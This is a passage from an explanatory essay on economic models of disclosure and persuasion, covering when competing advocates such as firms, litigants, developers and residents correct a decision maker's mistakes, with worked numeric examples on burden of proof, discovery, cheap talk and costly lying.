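When only 20 per cent of consumers are naive, the good firm earns 0.8 by charging 1, so it has little reason to cut its price to 0.3 to win them. The worthless firm can then charge a positive price. If that price were fixed, though, the good firm could often win the naive consumers with a small cut. No fixed pair of prices is therefore stable, and both firms vary theirs unpredictably. The good firm charges between 0.8 and 1, and the worthless firm charges between 0.5 and 0.7. Naive consumers buy the worthless product about 85 per cent of the time.

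The table applies the paper's formulas to cases where one product is good and the other worthless, with θ = 0.7. A consumer's gain is the true value of what she buys minus the price.

| Share of consumers who are naive | Average price of the good product | Naive consumers who buy the worthless one | Average gain, naive | Average gain, sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | – | – | 0 |
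| 20% | 0.97 | 85% | −0.48 | 0.03 |
| 60% | 0.59 | 43% | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 0% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Naive consumers think the worthless product is worth 0.7 whether they are a majority or a minority. When they are the majority, the good firm needs their business, so it protects them by setting a price low enough to overcome their mistake. Sophisticated consumers get the same low price. When naive consumers are a minority, winning them over isn't worth such a large price cut, so the good firm mostly leaves them to the other seller.

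In this market, the good firm would gain from correcting the mistake, but it cannot prove that the other product is worthless. With proof, it could sell to everyone at a price of 1 and earn 1, instead of 0.8 or 0.3. Ispano and Schwardmann note that it would always want to run comparative advertising that proved this to consumers.

Extra competitors can help or hurt. *Competitive pricing and quality disclosure to cursed consumers* (Ispano and Schwardmann 2016), an earlier draft, considers more than two firms. A second good firm solves the problem, because both good firms prove their quality and the price falls to zero. A second worthless firm makes consumers' choices worse when χ is below θ. The worthless sellers undercut each other until their price is zero, the good firm charges 1, and every naive consumer takes a worthless product, losing no money but going without a product that works.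 Adding competitors helps more reliably when the audience is sophisticated. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models senders who each disclose information about their own proposal to a single receiver, and finds that each discloses more as the number of senders grows, approaching full disclosure when there are very many.

Film studios may be a real example of this problem. Ispano and Schwardmann cite work by Brown, Camerer and Lovallo which suggests that cinemagoers are systematically fooled into seeing bad films that studios have kept from reviewers. Competing studios might like to warn them, but they don't have the film and so can't prove that it's bad.

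### Education campaigns and compulsory disclosure

An education campaign turns some naive consumers into sophisticated ones. With a single seller this can only help consumers, but with two sellers it can harm them, as the table shows. If a campaign cuts the naive share from 80 to 60 per cent, the good firm stops pricing for naive consumers, and its average price nearly doubles. Of those who remain naive, 43 per cent now buy the worthless product. The average gain falls even for the consumers the campaign educated, from 0.70 to 0.41.

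A campaign that starts from a small naive minority does better. If it cuts the naive share from 20 to 10 per cent, the people it reaches go from losing 0.48 on average to roughly breaking even. Those it misses lose more than before, about 0.60, but consumers as a whole lose slightly less.

If a law made both firms disclose and every consumer understood the disclosures, everyone would buy the good product at a price of 1, as they would if no consumers were naive. Where 20 per cent had been naive, the law would end their losses and cost the other consumers 0.03 each. Where 80 per cent had been naive, it would cost every consumer 0.70, which would go to the good firm. Full disclosure never leads fewer people to choose the right product, but it can leave consumers poorer because naive consumers' mistake had kept the price down.

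A disclosure law that lets firms hide the facts in small print has the same risks as a partial education campaign. It can leave a middling share of consumers naive, which is when the worthless firm earns most. Ispano and Schwardmann conclude that governments that adopt such policies should apply them thoroughly, and should look for evidence that people are buying bad products rather than evidence that they hold mistaken beliefs. They also warn officials about industry representatives who accept compulsory disclosure but want limits on how prominent it is.

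Ispano and Schwardmann also find that when firms can invest in quality, partial protection can reduce both investment and the share of consumers who choose well. But complete protection always raises total welfare in that version of the model.

### Giving rivals the means of proof

Comparative testing is the most direct remedy. If each drug company can commission a third party to run trials on both drugs, with as many groups of patients as it likes, Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition holds, and a joint venture between the companies cannot make consumers better informed than competition does. If each company can run trials only on its own drug, a joint venture sometimes can. A regulator can therefore help a good deal by ensuring that rivals can obtain samples and legally test them, provided they can afford the tests.

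A rival needs the other side's data to prove facts that nobody can learn from the product itself. Gentzkow and Kamenica illustrate this with two news organisations covering the same event. Each can publish at once from public information or let its reporters check the facts first. Checking makes the story more accurate, but the length of the delay shows how good the reporters are, and most are not good. If the organisations care little about accuracy, both therefore publish at once. An embargo that forced both to publish at the same later time would stop the delay from revealing the reporters' quality, but an organisation that cared nothing for accuracy might still skip the checking. Competition is guaranteed to reveal at least as much as collusion only if each organisation can also publish what the other's reporters found.

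Many legal systems have a version of this remedy, in which a litigant can demand relevant documents from his opponent. The defendant in the damages case can then obtain the record of the refund even if it is in the plaintiff's files.

Access to facts about a rival achieves little if an advocate is not allowed to use them. Janssen and Teteryatnikova (2016), in *Horizontal Product Differentiation*, study firms whose products suit different tastes. Full revelation is a possible outcome in every case they consider, and it is generally the only one when firms may describe their competitors' products and announce their prices at the same time.

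Industries have a reason to discourage comparative advertising. Anderson, Ciliberto and colleagues studied comparative advertisements for painkillers and found that they hurt the targeted brand more than they helped the advertiser. When the researchers simulated a ban, industry profits rose. A trade association's rule against naming competitors may therefore serve to protect profits, even if its stated purpose is fairness. US policy encourages truthful comparisons and opposes restrictions on them by broadcasters and self-regulating bodies.

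Anderson and Renault (2009), in *Comparative advertising*, find that when products are of similar quality, better information helps people find what suits them but also raises prices, so consumers may gain or lose. When qualities differ enough, the smaller firm advertises against the larger one and the larger firm's price falls, so consumers gain from both the better information and the lower price.

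Sometimes an advocate cannot get proof of facts about a rival. The decision maker can then put the burden of proof on each advocate for facts about his own side. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026) analyses a buyer facing two sellers who each know only their own quality and each design a test of it. In one example, each product is good with probability one half, independently of the other. The buyer gains as much from a good product as she loses from a bad one, and she can also buy nothing.

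If both sellers' tests are accurate and the buyer picks at random between two good products, each seller makes a sale three times in eight. Seller A can do better with a test that every product passes. Half the time, B's accurate test shows that B's product is bad. The buyer then has an even chance of getting a good product from A, and the model assumes that she buys when she is indifferent. A now sells half the time, so the sellers will not both keep testing accurately.

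Teja and colleagues show that the buyer can solve this by committing in advance to a rule for choosing between the sellers. Whatever the odds, some rule makes accurate testing an equilibrium and still gives her the best product available. In this example, it is enough for her to buy only from a seller who has proved that his product is good, and to toss a coin if both have, so a seller whose test passes everything sells nothing.

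The same rule solves the problem in the drug market. If the undemanding consumers refused any drug that nobody had shown to work for them, a company that tested would sell to 20 per cent of consumers if its rival did not test and to 18 per cent if its rival did. A company that did not test would sell nothing, so both would test.

A naive decision maker can follow such a rule without thinking about anybody's motives, as long as someone writes it for her and she sticks to it. Medicines regulators enforce something close to it when they keep untested drugs off the market. The drawback is that a seller who has a good product but no way to prove it also sells nothing.

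## Do the advocates know the facts, and can they afford to prove them?

An advocate who would gain from correcting a mistake may not know the truth, or may find that proving it would cost him more than the correction would save. The proof that a wrong decision cannot last does not account for either problem.

### Silence from an advocate who may know nothing

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price without changing the firm's prospects. If investors were sure that the manager had a forecast, unravelling would force him to publish it. Dye answered that the manager may not have one and cannot prove that he doesn't, so investors who hear nothing cannot tell whether he is uninformed or hiding bad news.

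A sophisticated reader allows for both possibilities. Write p for the probability that the advocate knows the fact, and π for her estimate before she hears anything. Write H for the probability that the fact, if he knows it, is one he would hide, and m for the average value of the facts he would hide. Then

estimate after silence = [(1 − p)·π + p·H·m] / [(1 − p) + p·H].

The first term covers the ignorant advocate, whose silence says nothing about the fact, and the second covers the one who is hiding something.

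Suppose the machine seller knows the quality, on the scale from 1 to 5, only half the time. If the buyer expects him to hide qualities 1 and 2, she estimates the quality of a silent seller's machine at (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 1.5) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 1.8 / 0.7 ≈ 2.57. A seller who knows the quality is 2 therefore stays silent, while one who knows it is 3 speaks, so unravelling stops partway. If the seller knows the quality 90 per cent of the time, her estimate after silence falls to 1.71 and he hides only quality 1.

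An honest seller who doesn't know his machine's quality now loses money when he stays silent. His machine is worth 3 on average, but the buyer values it at only 2.57 because other silent sellers might be hiding bad news.

### One side knows more than the other

Suppose a planner has to judge a project that is equally likely to be worthwhile (+1) or harmful (−1). The developer wants her estimate to be high, and a residents' group wants it to be low. The developer knows the truth with probability 0.9 and the residents with probability 0.3, and whoever knows it can prove it for free. Each side speaks only when it knows the truth and the truth favors it.

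A naive planner keeps her estimate at 0 when she hears nothing. A sophisticated one knows that silence follows a worthwhile project 10 per cent of the time and a harmful one 70 per cent of the time, so a silent case is seven times as likely to be harmful as worthwhile. If a and b are the probabilities that the developer and the residents know the truth, her estimate after silence is (b − a)/(2 − a − b), which here is −0.6/0.8 = −0.75.

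| Project | Chance that someone proves the truth | Naive planner's average estimate | Sophisticated planner's average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worthwhile (+1) | 90% | +0.90 | +0.825 |
| Harmful (−1) | 30% | −0.30 | −0.825 |
| Both together | 60% | +0.30 | 0 |

The naive planner believes only what somebody has proved to her, yet her estimates lean towards the developer by 0.30 on average. Since interests are fully opposed, nobody lies, and each side can prove whatever it knows, the whole lean comes from the difference between the two sides' chances of knowing the facts, 0.9 and 0.3.

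Making the two sides equally knowledgeable removes the lean but may not improve accuracy. The error in the next table is the squared gap between the planner's estimate and the truth, averaged over all cases, so always answering 0 would score 1. For the naive planner, this error is also the share of cases in which nobody proves anything.

| Developer knows | Residents know | Naive planner's average estimate | Naive planner's error | Sophisticated planner's error |
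|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | +0.30 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0 | +0.45 | 0.55 | 0.18 |

Two equally ignorant advocates give the naive planner a perfectly balanced estimate that is wrong in 70 per cent of cases. She would make fewer mistakes with the unequal pair in the first row, although those mistakes would mostly favour the developer. Anyone who wants to level the two sides therefore needs to ask whether he is strengthening the weaker one or weakening the stronger. Froeb and Kobayashi's jury does well because the two sides' selections of evidence offset each other, but that cannot happen here, because an advocate who knows nothing has no evidence to select from.

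In the last row, only the developer ever knows the truth. A project's harm then never comes to light, because only he could reveal it and doing so would hurt him. The naive planner is misled more as the developer becomes better informed, and his average estimate would rise to +0.50 if the developer always knew the truth. A sophisticated planner benefits from a better-informed developer, because if the developer always knows the truth, his silence reveals that the project is harmful.

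### Two advocates or one investigator

Instead of relying on the parties, a court can have someone investigate. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared an arbitrator who investigates with one who invites two opposing parties to make their cases. He assumed that the investigating arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two parties, and found the adversarial procedure strictly better. Its advantage comes from the burden of proof, because an arbitrator who assigns the burden well can learn something even when neither side proves its case.

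Shin's 1996 draft of the same paper attributes the advantage to increasing returns. Each improvement in an interested party's information is worth more than the one before, which is not true of an investigator's information. The planner's case is much simpler than Shin's model, but it shows why. If the residents' knowledge stays at 0.3 and the developer's rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the sophisticated planner's error falls from 0.70 to 0.51. If the developer's knowledge then rises to 0.9, the error falls to 0.18. The more the developer usually knows, the more the planner can infer from his silence. An investigator who finds nothing has no evidence for either side. With a 0.6 chance of finding the truth, the average of 0.9 and 0.3, his error is 0.40.

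The naive planner's error is also 0.40. She infers nothing from an advocate's silence, so she gets none of the advantage that Shin found and does no better with two advocates than with the investigator. She does worse in one respect, because her blank files are mostly on bad projects, while the investigator's are spread equally across good and bad ones.

But a burden of proof can replace the inference she fails to make. Suppose she must either permit the project or refuse it, and tosses a coin when she hears nothing. She is then wrong in 20 per cent of cases, as the investigator is. If a rule requires her to refuse unless the developer proves the project worthwhile, she is wrong only when it is worthwhile and he doesn't know it, which is 5 per cent of cases. A sophisticated planner would do no better. If the rule puts the burden on the residents instead, she permits every harmful project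 that they fail to expose and is wrong in 35 per cent of cases, which is much worse than tossing a coin. So Shin's advantage holds even with a naive judge if whoever writes the rule knows which side is better informed.

That is a strong assumption for sophisticated judges as well. A planner who wrongly thought that the residents were the well-informed side would read silence as +0.75, and her error would be 1.08, worse than if she had ignored the advocates. In *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, Bull and Watson (2017) describe a related danger with juries. Their defendant may have a video that shows him at a stadium 20 miles away, 40 minutes before a robbery. The video counts mildly in his favour, but a jury may also ask what sort of defendant would produce it. An innocent man who fears that it will look like a prepared alibi leaves it out, while a guilty one who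 expects to be believed shows it. A jury that guesses wrongly about who shows such videos then moves in the wrong direction, even though everyone has reasoned correctly from what they believe about the others. Bull and Watson conclude that courts may do well to exclude some relevant evidence. In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) weigh the parties' better information against an investigator's neutrality and find that neither the adversarial nor the inquisitorial regime is always better.

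### When two experts on the same side do better

The case for opposed advocates is also weaker when the decision maker can choose her experts. In *Strategic information revelation when experts compete to influence* (Bhattacharya and Mukherjee, 2013), each expert has some chance of knowing the best decision and always prefers one particular decision. The best panel may consist of experts who prefer the same decision, and a better-informed expert is not always an improvement. *On the Optimality of Diverse Expert Panels in Persuasion Games* (Bhattacharya, Goltsman and Mukherjee, 2017) gives the conditions under which experts with the same preference make the best panel.

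Suppose the best decision is a number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely, and each of two experts knows it half the time. If one expert wants 0 and the other wants 1, each reveals the numbers on his own side of the middle, so the decision maker learns the answer half the time, wherever it lies. When both are silent, she chooses 0.5, as she would with no experts. If both experts want 1 and their knowledge is independent, a sophisticated decision maker takes silence from both as a sign that the number is low and chooses one third. She learns numbers above one third 75 per cent of the time, because either expert will reveal them if he knows them, but she never learns numbers below it. The table shows her average squared error.

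| Panel | Sophisticated decision maker | Naive decision maker |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed experts | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Both on one side, knowledge independent | 0.037 | 0.052 |
| Both on one side, always informed together | 0.057 | 0.063 |

The like-minded panel wins only in the middle row of the sophisticated column, because two independent experts are more likely than one to know a given number and the decision maker can correct for what they hide. If the experts draw on the same sources, the second adds nothing to the first, and the opposed panel is better. In this example, both experts are ignorant 25 per cent of the time when their knowledge is independent, and the opposed panel takes over once that figure passes about 30 per cent. Bhattacharya and colleagues prove that such a threshold always exists in their model. They also show that the like-minded panel wins with independent experts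 under fairly standard conditions, roughly that extreme states are not too common and that large mistakes are not disproportionately harmful.

A naive decision maker should prefer the opposed panel in every row. If x is the chance that an expert is ignorant, opposed experts leave a share x of the cases unrevealed, while two independent experts on the same side leave (1 + x²)/2, which is never smaller. An opposed, equally informed pair is also the only panel with which she loses nothing by being naive, because when both experts stay silent, she is right to keep her original beliefs.

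### Proof at a price

Proof usually costs something, and neither side will correct an error smaller than the cost of correcting it. Suppose either side must spend 15 to prove the true loss to the court that expects a loss of 40. If the true loss is 30, the defendant would save only 10 by proving it, so he pays the 40. The court therefore awards 40 for every loss between 25 and 55.

Those errors balance only if proof costs both sides the same. Suppose it costs the plaintiff 30, because she must hire an engineer, and the defendant 5, because he employs one. Then a plaintiff with a loss of 65 accepts 40, while the defendant contests the award whenever the loss is below 35. If true losses are spread evenly between 0 and 80, the average award is about 34.5 instead of 40, so the naive court favours the party with cheaper proof.

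*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, by Kartik, Lee and Suen, studies how such costs change what one advocate does when another joins him. The decision maker is sophisticated, and each advocate may or may not have evidence of his own, separate from the other's. They start from the case where messages are free, in which a second advocate doesn't change what the first one does. Each advocate wants his message to leave the best possible impression, and the message that does so before the other speaks also does so afterwards. The decision maker still gains from the second advocate because she hears more evidence.

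This changes when disclosure costs money. Consider an advocate whose evidence is only just worth the expense of showing. He shows it because, if he kept quiet, the decision maker would think worse of his case than he does. Now add a second advocate. The first expects the second's evidence, on average, to move her closer to the truth, which he thinks is more favorable to him than what she would otherwise believe. He therefore expects part of the correction without paying for it, and stays quiet. This holds even if the second advocate is an opponent, since the argument depends only on their evidence being informative.

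Kartik, Lee and Suen give an example in which the loss outweighs the gain. The decision maker thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. Each advocate has evidence 80 per cent of the time. That evidence is conclusive 30 per cent of the time, and otherwise it is right seven times in ten. Showing evidence costs an advocate 0.36, on a scale where moving her from certain disbelief to certain belief is worth 1 to the advocate.

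1. A single advocate with weak favourable evidence can move her belief to 0.70, which is worth 0.34 after the cost. If he kept quiet she would believe the claim with probability 0.307, so he speaks.
2. With an opponent present, his expected result from silence rises to at least 0.341. That is slightly more than 0.34, so he now keeps his weak evidence to himself, and his opponent does the same.
3. Both still show conclusive evidence. Her average squared error is 0.1864 with the one advocate and 0.19 with the two.

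The harm is small, about 2 per cent, and it takes a cost of more than a third of everything at stake to produce it. The example shows that an opponent can do harm, but not how often he does. The harm also depends on how the decision maker interprets silence. A naive one would stay at 0.5 when she heard nothing, so a lone advocate would never pay to show her weak evidence. Her error would be 0.22 with one advocate and 0.19 with two, so the opponent would help her.

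Lowering the cost of disclosure can backfire in the same way. If the cost in this example were 0.38 instead of 0.36, there would be an equilibrium in which one advocate shows all his favourable evidence and the other shows none, and the sophisticated decision maker would be back at 0.1864.

When hiding evidence costs money, because an auditor or whistleblower may expose it, each advocate instead discloses more when the others do. An advocate who is only just willing to hide evidence knows that the decision maker will then think better of his case than she should. He expects other people's evidence to lower her opinion, so hiding is worth less to him. Kartik, Lee and Suen conclude that in this case she always gains from more advocates. They suggest that it applies to prosecutors who must hand over evidence and financial advisers with a legal duty to their clients, and that disclosure costs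 are more likely to dominate in litigation and in company reports that competitors can read.

The result that a rival changes nothing when messages are free also depends on the advocates having separate evidence. If two opposed advocates may know the same fact, each discloses less than he would alone, because the decision maker can now attribute silence to either of them. A seller who knows his machine's quality 90 per cent of the time hides only quality 1 when he is alone. When he faces an equally informed competitor, he can also hide quality 2, because silence now suggests a quality of 3. The buyer is still better off in this case, because the competitor reveals qualities 1 and 2 whenever he knows them.

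### Who will do the searching

Advocates also have to search for facts, and here the case for opposed interests is stronger. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argue that two partisans are easier to motivate than one neutral investigator. Suppose there may be evidence for a change in one direction, the other, or both. Each search costs 1 and succeeds half the time. The person who commissions the work cannot see how hard anyone looked and can only tie the fee to the resulting decision.

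An investigator who earns a fee whenever the evidence leads to a change collects it half the time if he searches one side. If he searches both, he still collects it half the time, because he must find evidence on exactly one side. Evidence on both sides cancels out and changes nothing. The second search adds nothing to his income, so no fee, however large, will make him do it. Two advocates who each earn a fee of 4 when the decision goes their way will both search. Each wins a quarter of the time, when he finds evidence and the other doesn't, which is enough to cover his cost. A later paper, *Partisan Advocates*, finds that agents who already favour one side cost less to hire than impartial ones.

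*Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) points the opposite way. In its model, experts pay to gather evidence and then choose what to reveal. Each expert gathers less when others gather more, and a decision maker may prefer to hear one biased expert even when an opposed one is available. The two results apply to different settings. Dewatripont and Tirole's decision maker designs the advocates' fees, while the later paper's experts receive no fee for gathering evidence and care directly about what the decision maker believes. Litigants and lobbyists resemble the later paper's experts.

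People who pay for their own searches also search as much as they can afford. If each search has a 30 per cent chance of finding the proof, residents who can pay for one search will know the truth with probability 0.3, and a developer who can pay for six will know it with probability 0.88. This is almost exactly the unequal contest the planner began with, even if the two sides have the same honesty, skill and access. The naive planner's estimates lean towards the developer by 0.29.

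### Ways to restore the balance

Compulsory discovery, a litigant's right to see the opponent's documents, also evens out what the two sides know. If the developer and the residents pool their knowledge, each knows the truth unless both were ignorant beforehand, which happens 7 per cent of the time. The naive planner's lean disappears and her error falls from 0.40 to 0.07, less than half the sophisticated planner's error without discovery. Sharing documents gives the two sides the same sources, and those are the conditions under which Bhattacharya and colleagues favour an opposed panel.

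Discovery's weakness is that it discourages searching. Without it, the developer can reveal good news, which raises the naive planner's estimate from 0 to +1, and hide bad news, so searching can only help him. If he must hand over whatever he finds, bad news lowers her estimate by as much as good news raises it, and he gains nothing on average from searching. Discovery therefore works better for records that people keep anyway, such as repair bills and accident logs, than for studies that nobody has to commission.

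Putting the burden of proof on the better-informed side cut the planner's error rate from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. Existing rules often assign the burden on another basis. The arbitration rules of the United Nations trade law commission, quoted in O'Malley's *Rules of Evidence in International Arbitration* (2012), make each party prove the facts on which it relies. This helps the planner if the developer has to apply for permission, but not if the residents must sue to stop him, because they then have to prove a harm that he is three times as likely to know about. The choice matters most when there is little evidence, and Garnett notes in *Demystifying the Burden of Proof in International Arbitration* that the burden may then decide the outcome.

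A rule maker who cannot tell which party knows more has less information to guide the decision. Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, studied an arbitrator who sets compensation and cannot verify how much the parties know, so the unravelling argument does not apply. In some equilibria, the arbitrator can still use a simple rule based only on how likely the various amounts are. *Preponderance of Evidence*, an analysis of negligence cases in which the litigants have unequal access to evidence, finds that the ordinary common-law standard gives people the strongest incentive to take care, and that the best assignment of the burden of proof follows from the same principle, if litigation costs nothing. For the planner, that principle means deciding for whichever side is more likely to be right given the silence.

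Any burden of proof makes some parties lose when they should win. A developer with a worthwhile project loses one case in ten because it cannot show the project's worth, and a small firm without the money for studies would lose far more often. Placing the burden on developers because they are generally well informed is unfair to those who are not.

Penalties for concealment have no such side effect, provided officials can tell hiding from ignorance. Suppose burying a harmful report is worth 100,000 to the developer, and inspectors uncover buried reports 20 per cent of the time. The fine must exceed 500,000 to make him publish. If the residents would expose the harm 30 per cent of the time anyway, burying the report is worth only 70,000, and a fine just over 350,000 is enough. Rivals and penalties strengthen each other in this example, as Kartik, Lee and Suen predict. The usual obstacle to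 such penalties is a low rate of detection. Kartik, Lee and Suen cite the case of Honda, which the American road-safety regulator fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years.

Funding the weaker side is the most direct way to address unequal budgets, and diminishing returns make it cheap. A second search raises the residents' chance of knowing the truth by 21 percentage points, while a seventh would raise the developer's by less than 4. Even moving one search from the developer to the residents, with no new money, cuts the naive planner's lean from 0.29 to 0.16 and her error from 0.41 to 0.33. But the same transfer would raise a sophisticated planner's error from 0.20 to 0.25, because the developer nearly always knew the truth and she could learn a lot from his silence. She would gain only from new money that left the developer's searches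 alone. And if experts gather less when others gather more, a subsidy to the residents may lead the developer to search less, so part of the subsidy would only replace searches he would have paid for himself.

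## Can the claims be proved or refuted?

In every contest so far, advocates could hide the truth but could not contradict it. Judges, buyers and voters often hear from people who can lie. A candidate who forecasts 50,000 new jobs could just as easily say 100,000, so the forecast is cheap talk. An expert witness who inflates an estimate risks his reputation, and the risk grows the further he inflates it. Some false claims are safe until somebody produces a document that contradicts them. The proof that a wrong decision cannot last applies only to claims the advocate can prove outright, such as a bank balance. The easier it is for advocates to lie, the more the decision maker has to know about them.

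### Two opposed experts and free talk

Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise* (2001) considers a decision maker who consults two experts in turn. Both experts know the facts and can say anything without penalty. Consulting both is never better than consulting one if they are biased in the same direction, but it is always better if they are biased in opposite directions. Even then, the decision maker does not learn everything unless the experts can also rebut each other.

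Miura (2012) explains in *Strategic Communication Games* that the decision maker gains because she can use the conflict between the experts to make each check the other. Suppose a planner wants to allow the right number of flats on a site. She knows that the developer wants 20 more and the residents want 20 fewer. The developer speaks first. She accepts his figure unless the residents name one they would not prefer to his if his were right. In that case they would be as happy with 40 fewer flats as with his figure, so she believes them only if they name a figure at least 40 below his.

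Suppose the right number is 100. If the developer says 100, the residents can only get 60 or less by disputing it, which is no better for them than 100, so they let his figure stand. If he says 120, they say 80, which is exactly what they want, and the decision maker believes them. The developer does better to tell the truth, because he then gets 100 instead of 80.

The gap of 40 is twice the planner's estimate of the residents' bias, so she has to estimate that bias correctly. If the residents really want only 10 fewer flats, not 20, the developer can say 110. The highest answer she would then believe from the residents is 70, which is as far from the 90 they want as 110 is, so they gain nothing by giving it. She allows 110 flats, 10 too many, because she misjudged their bias by 10.

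The method also fails near the end of a scale. On a site that should have 10 flats, the developer can safely ask for 30, because the residents would have to answer with a negative number. Miura notes that Krishna and Morgan ruled out full revelation because their scale had ends. On a scale without ends, the method achieves full revelation.

*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that when a decision covers more than one issue, several experts can almost always reveal everything, however large the conflict of interest. Suppose the developer wants too many flats but has no stake in parking, while a motoring club wants too much parking but has no stake in the flats. The planner can ask the developer about parking and the club about flats, and neither has a reason to lie. If the developer and the residents disagree only about flats, she has nobody disinterested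 to ask about them.

Miura adds that this scheme generally fails if one expert hears the other before speaking. Opposed experts can also strike bargains across issues. For example, two experts who could never agree on the total tax on alcohol might both recommend taxing wine too little and whisky too much. Miura finds that full revelation is still possible with two issues if the experts' biases are opposed, but the listener has to interpret their statements in a more complicated way.

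Krishna and Morgan, like Battaglini, assume that the experts know the same facts. Adding experts does not always make up for the lack of proof. In the cheap-talk model of *Communication with Multiple Senders* (2025), the receiver cannot fully learn the state, no matter how many senders there are.

None of this helps a naive planner, because she would need to know which way each expert leans and, in the first example, by how much. A rule someone else wrote for her would go wrong as soon as the residents' bias changed.

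### Splitting the difference

A naive listener who hears two conflicting figures may average them. Whether averaging works depends on what each advocate loses by lying. The calculation below is an illustration, not a published result.

The truth is θ, and the two advocates report r₁ and r₂. The decision is the average of the reports, d = (r₁ + r₂)/2. Advocate 1 gains 1 for each unit increase in d, and advocate 2 gains 1 for each unit decrease. A lie of size x reduces advocate i's payoff by ½kᵢx², so doubling a lie quadruples the penalty.

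1. Raising r₁ by one unit raises the decision by half a unit, which is worth ½ to advocate 1.
2. Stretching a lie that already has size x costs him k₁x per extra unit. He stops when k₁x = ½, so he exaggerates by 1/(2k₁).
3. Advocate 2 understates by 1/(2k₂) for the same reason.
4. The decision therefore misses the truth by half the difference between the two lies:

d − θ = ¼(1/k₁ − 1/k₂).

If the advocates' costs are equal, their lies cancel and the decision is right, however large the lies are. Each advocate's best lie depends only on his own cost, so he doesn't have to predict what the other will do. In the table, advocate 1's cost stays at 0.25 while his opponent's varies.

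| Opponent's cost of lying | Advocate 1 exaggerates by | Opponent understates by | Error in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opponent | 4 | – | +4 |
| 0.04 | 2 | 12.5 | −5.25 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | +0.75 |
| So high that he never lies | 2 | 0 | +1 |

This listener ends up further from the truth when one advocate is honest and the other exaggerates than when both are equally dishonest, because she gives the accurate figure and the inflated one the same weight. An opponent who faces very little penalty for lying is worse than no opponent.

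The lies also cancel only if the scale has room for both of them. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 100, the truth is 30, and both advocates have a cost of 0.01, so each wants to lie by 50. Advocate 1 says 80. Advocate 2 wants to say −20 but has to stop at 0, so the average is 40 instead of 30. If the cost is zero, the reports are 100 and 0 whatever the truth is, so the listener always decides on 50 and learns nothing.

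### A listener who knows what lies cost

A sophisticated listener who knew the two costs in the table could subtract the expected error. Vaccari (2023), in *Competition in costly talk*, describes such a model by Emons and Fluet, in which two opposed parties exaggerate in opposite directions and the listener infers the truth. Their listener can choose any number, and Vaccari shows that the result changes when the listener has only two options.

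Suppose a planner must permit or refuse a project whose value is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 10. She wants to permit it if the value is positive. The developer gains 10 from permission, and each unit of exaggeration costs him 2, so he will exaggerate by up to 5. If nobody opposes him, the outcome depends on how sceptical the planner is.

| Planner | Permits if he reports at least | Bad projects she permits | Share of all cases she gets wrong |
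|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0 | Those worth −5 to 0 | 25% |
| Sophisticated but lenient | 2.5 | Those worth −2.5 to 0 | 12.5% |
| Sophisticated and strict | 5 | None | 0% |

The lenient planner knows that the developer reports 2.5 for every project worth between −2.5 and 2.5. Those projects are worth zero on average, so she is just willing to permit them. The strict planner demands a report that no developer with a bad project would find worth making. A naive planner could follow the strict rule too, but whoever wrote it for her would have to know how much the developer gains from permission and loses by lying.

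When the residents also report, with the same stakes and costs, the planner in Vaccari's model does best to follow whichever side makes the more extreme report. If the project's value is −2, a report of +3 can still be worth its cost to the developer. Residents who honestly reported −2 would then lose, so they have a reason to exaggerate even though they are right to oppose the project. In borderline cases, each side therefore exaggerates some of the time and tells the truth otherwise, and the planner sometimes makes the wrong decision. When the project is clearly good or clearly bad, both sides tell the truth.

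A naive planner who averaged the two reports and permitted the project if the average was positive would make the same choices as the sophisticated planner, because the average has the same sign as the more extreme report. This is true only when the two sides are evenly matched. Otherwise, the sophisticated planner shifts the burden of proof according to each side's bias and lying costs, while the averaging planner still treats them alike.

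Vaccari also finds equilibria in which the planner always decides correctly, but he considers them fragile. They require her to believe that any unexpected report came from a sender who had deliberately harmed himself.

Sanesi and Vaccari use this model to ask when adding a second, oppositely biased source improves decisions. The second source restrains the first, but it also lies. They find that it helps if its cost of lying is high enough, because as that cost rises, the mistakes it causes disappear while it still restrains the first source. Two equally matched sources are better than one, provided the likely outcome is selected by the same standard in both cases. A planner as strict as the one in the last row of the table could do worse with two sources than with one.

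A sophisticated listener can therefore rely on an honest second source, knowing that it has little scope to lie, while an averaging listener gives that source half the weight whatever its record.

### Claims that one document can sink

Advocates who can make false claims may still be unable to forge the evidence that contradicts them. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, look for rules that lead a decision maker to the truth even if she knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. They find that speakers need to be able to prove surprisingly little if she knows that they want different decisions, because somebody will have a reason to correct any mistake. Lipman and Seppi (1992), in *Partial Provability in Communication Games*, reach a similar conclusion about equilibrium and mention trials, lobbying, political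 debates and contests for control of companies as applications.

In a simple example, a warehouse holding five identical machines, each worth 10, burns down. The fire destroys machines 1, 2 and 3, so the right award is 30. Both sides know which machines were destroyed, but the court does not. The plaintiff can show the wreck of any machine that burned, and the defendant can show any machine that still works. The court accepts the plaintiff's list of destroyed machines unless the defendant disproves an item on it. In that case, it accepts the defendant's list unless the plaintiff disproves it, and so on until neither side objects.

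1. If the plaintiff lists machines 1, 2 and 3, the defendant has nothing that contradicts him. The court awards 30, and nobody has had to prove anything.
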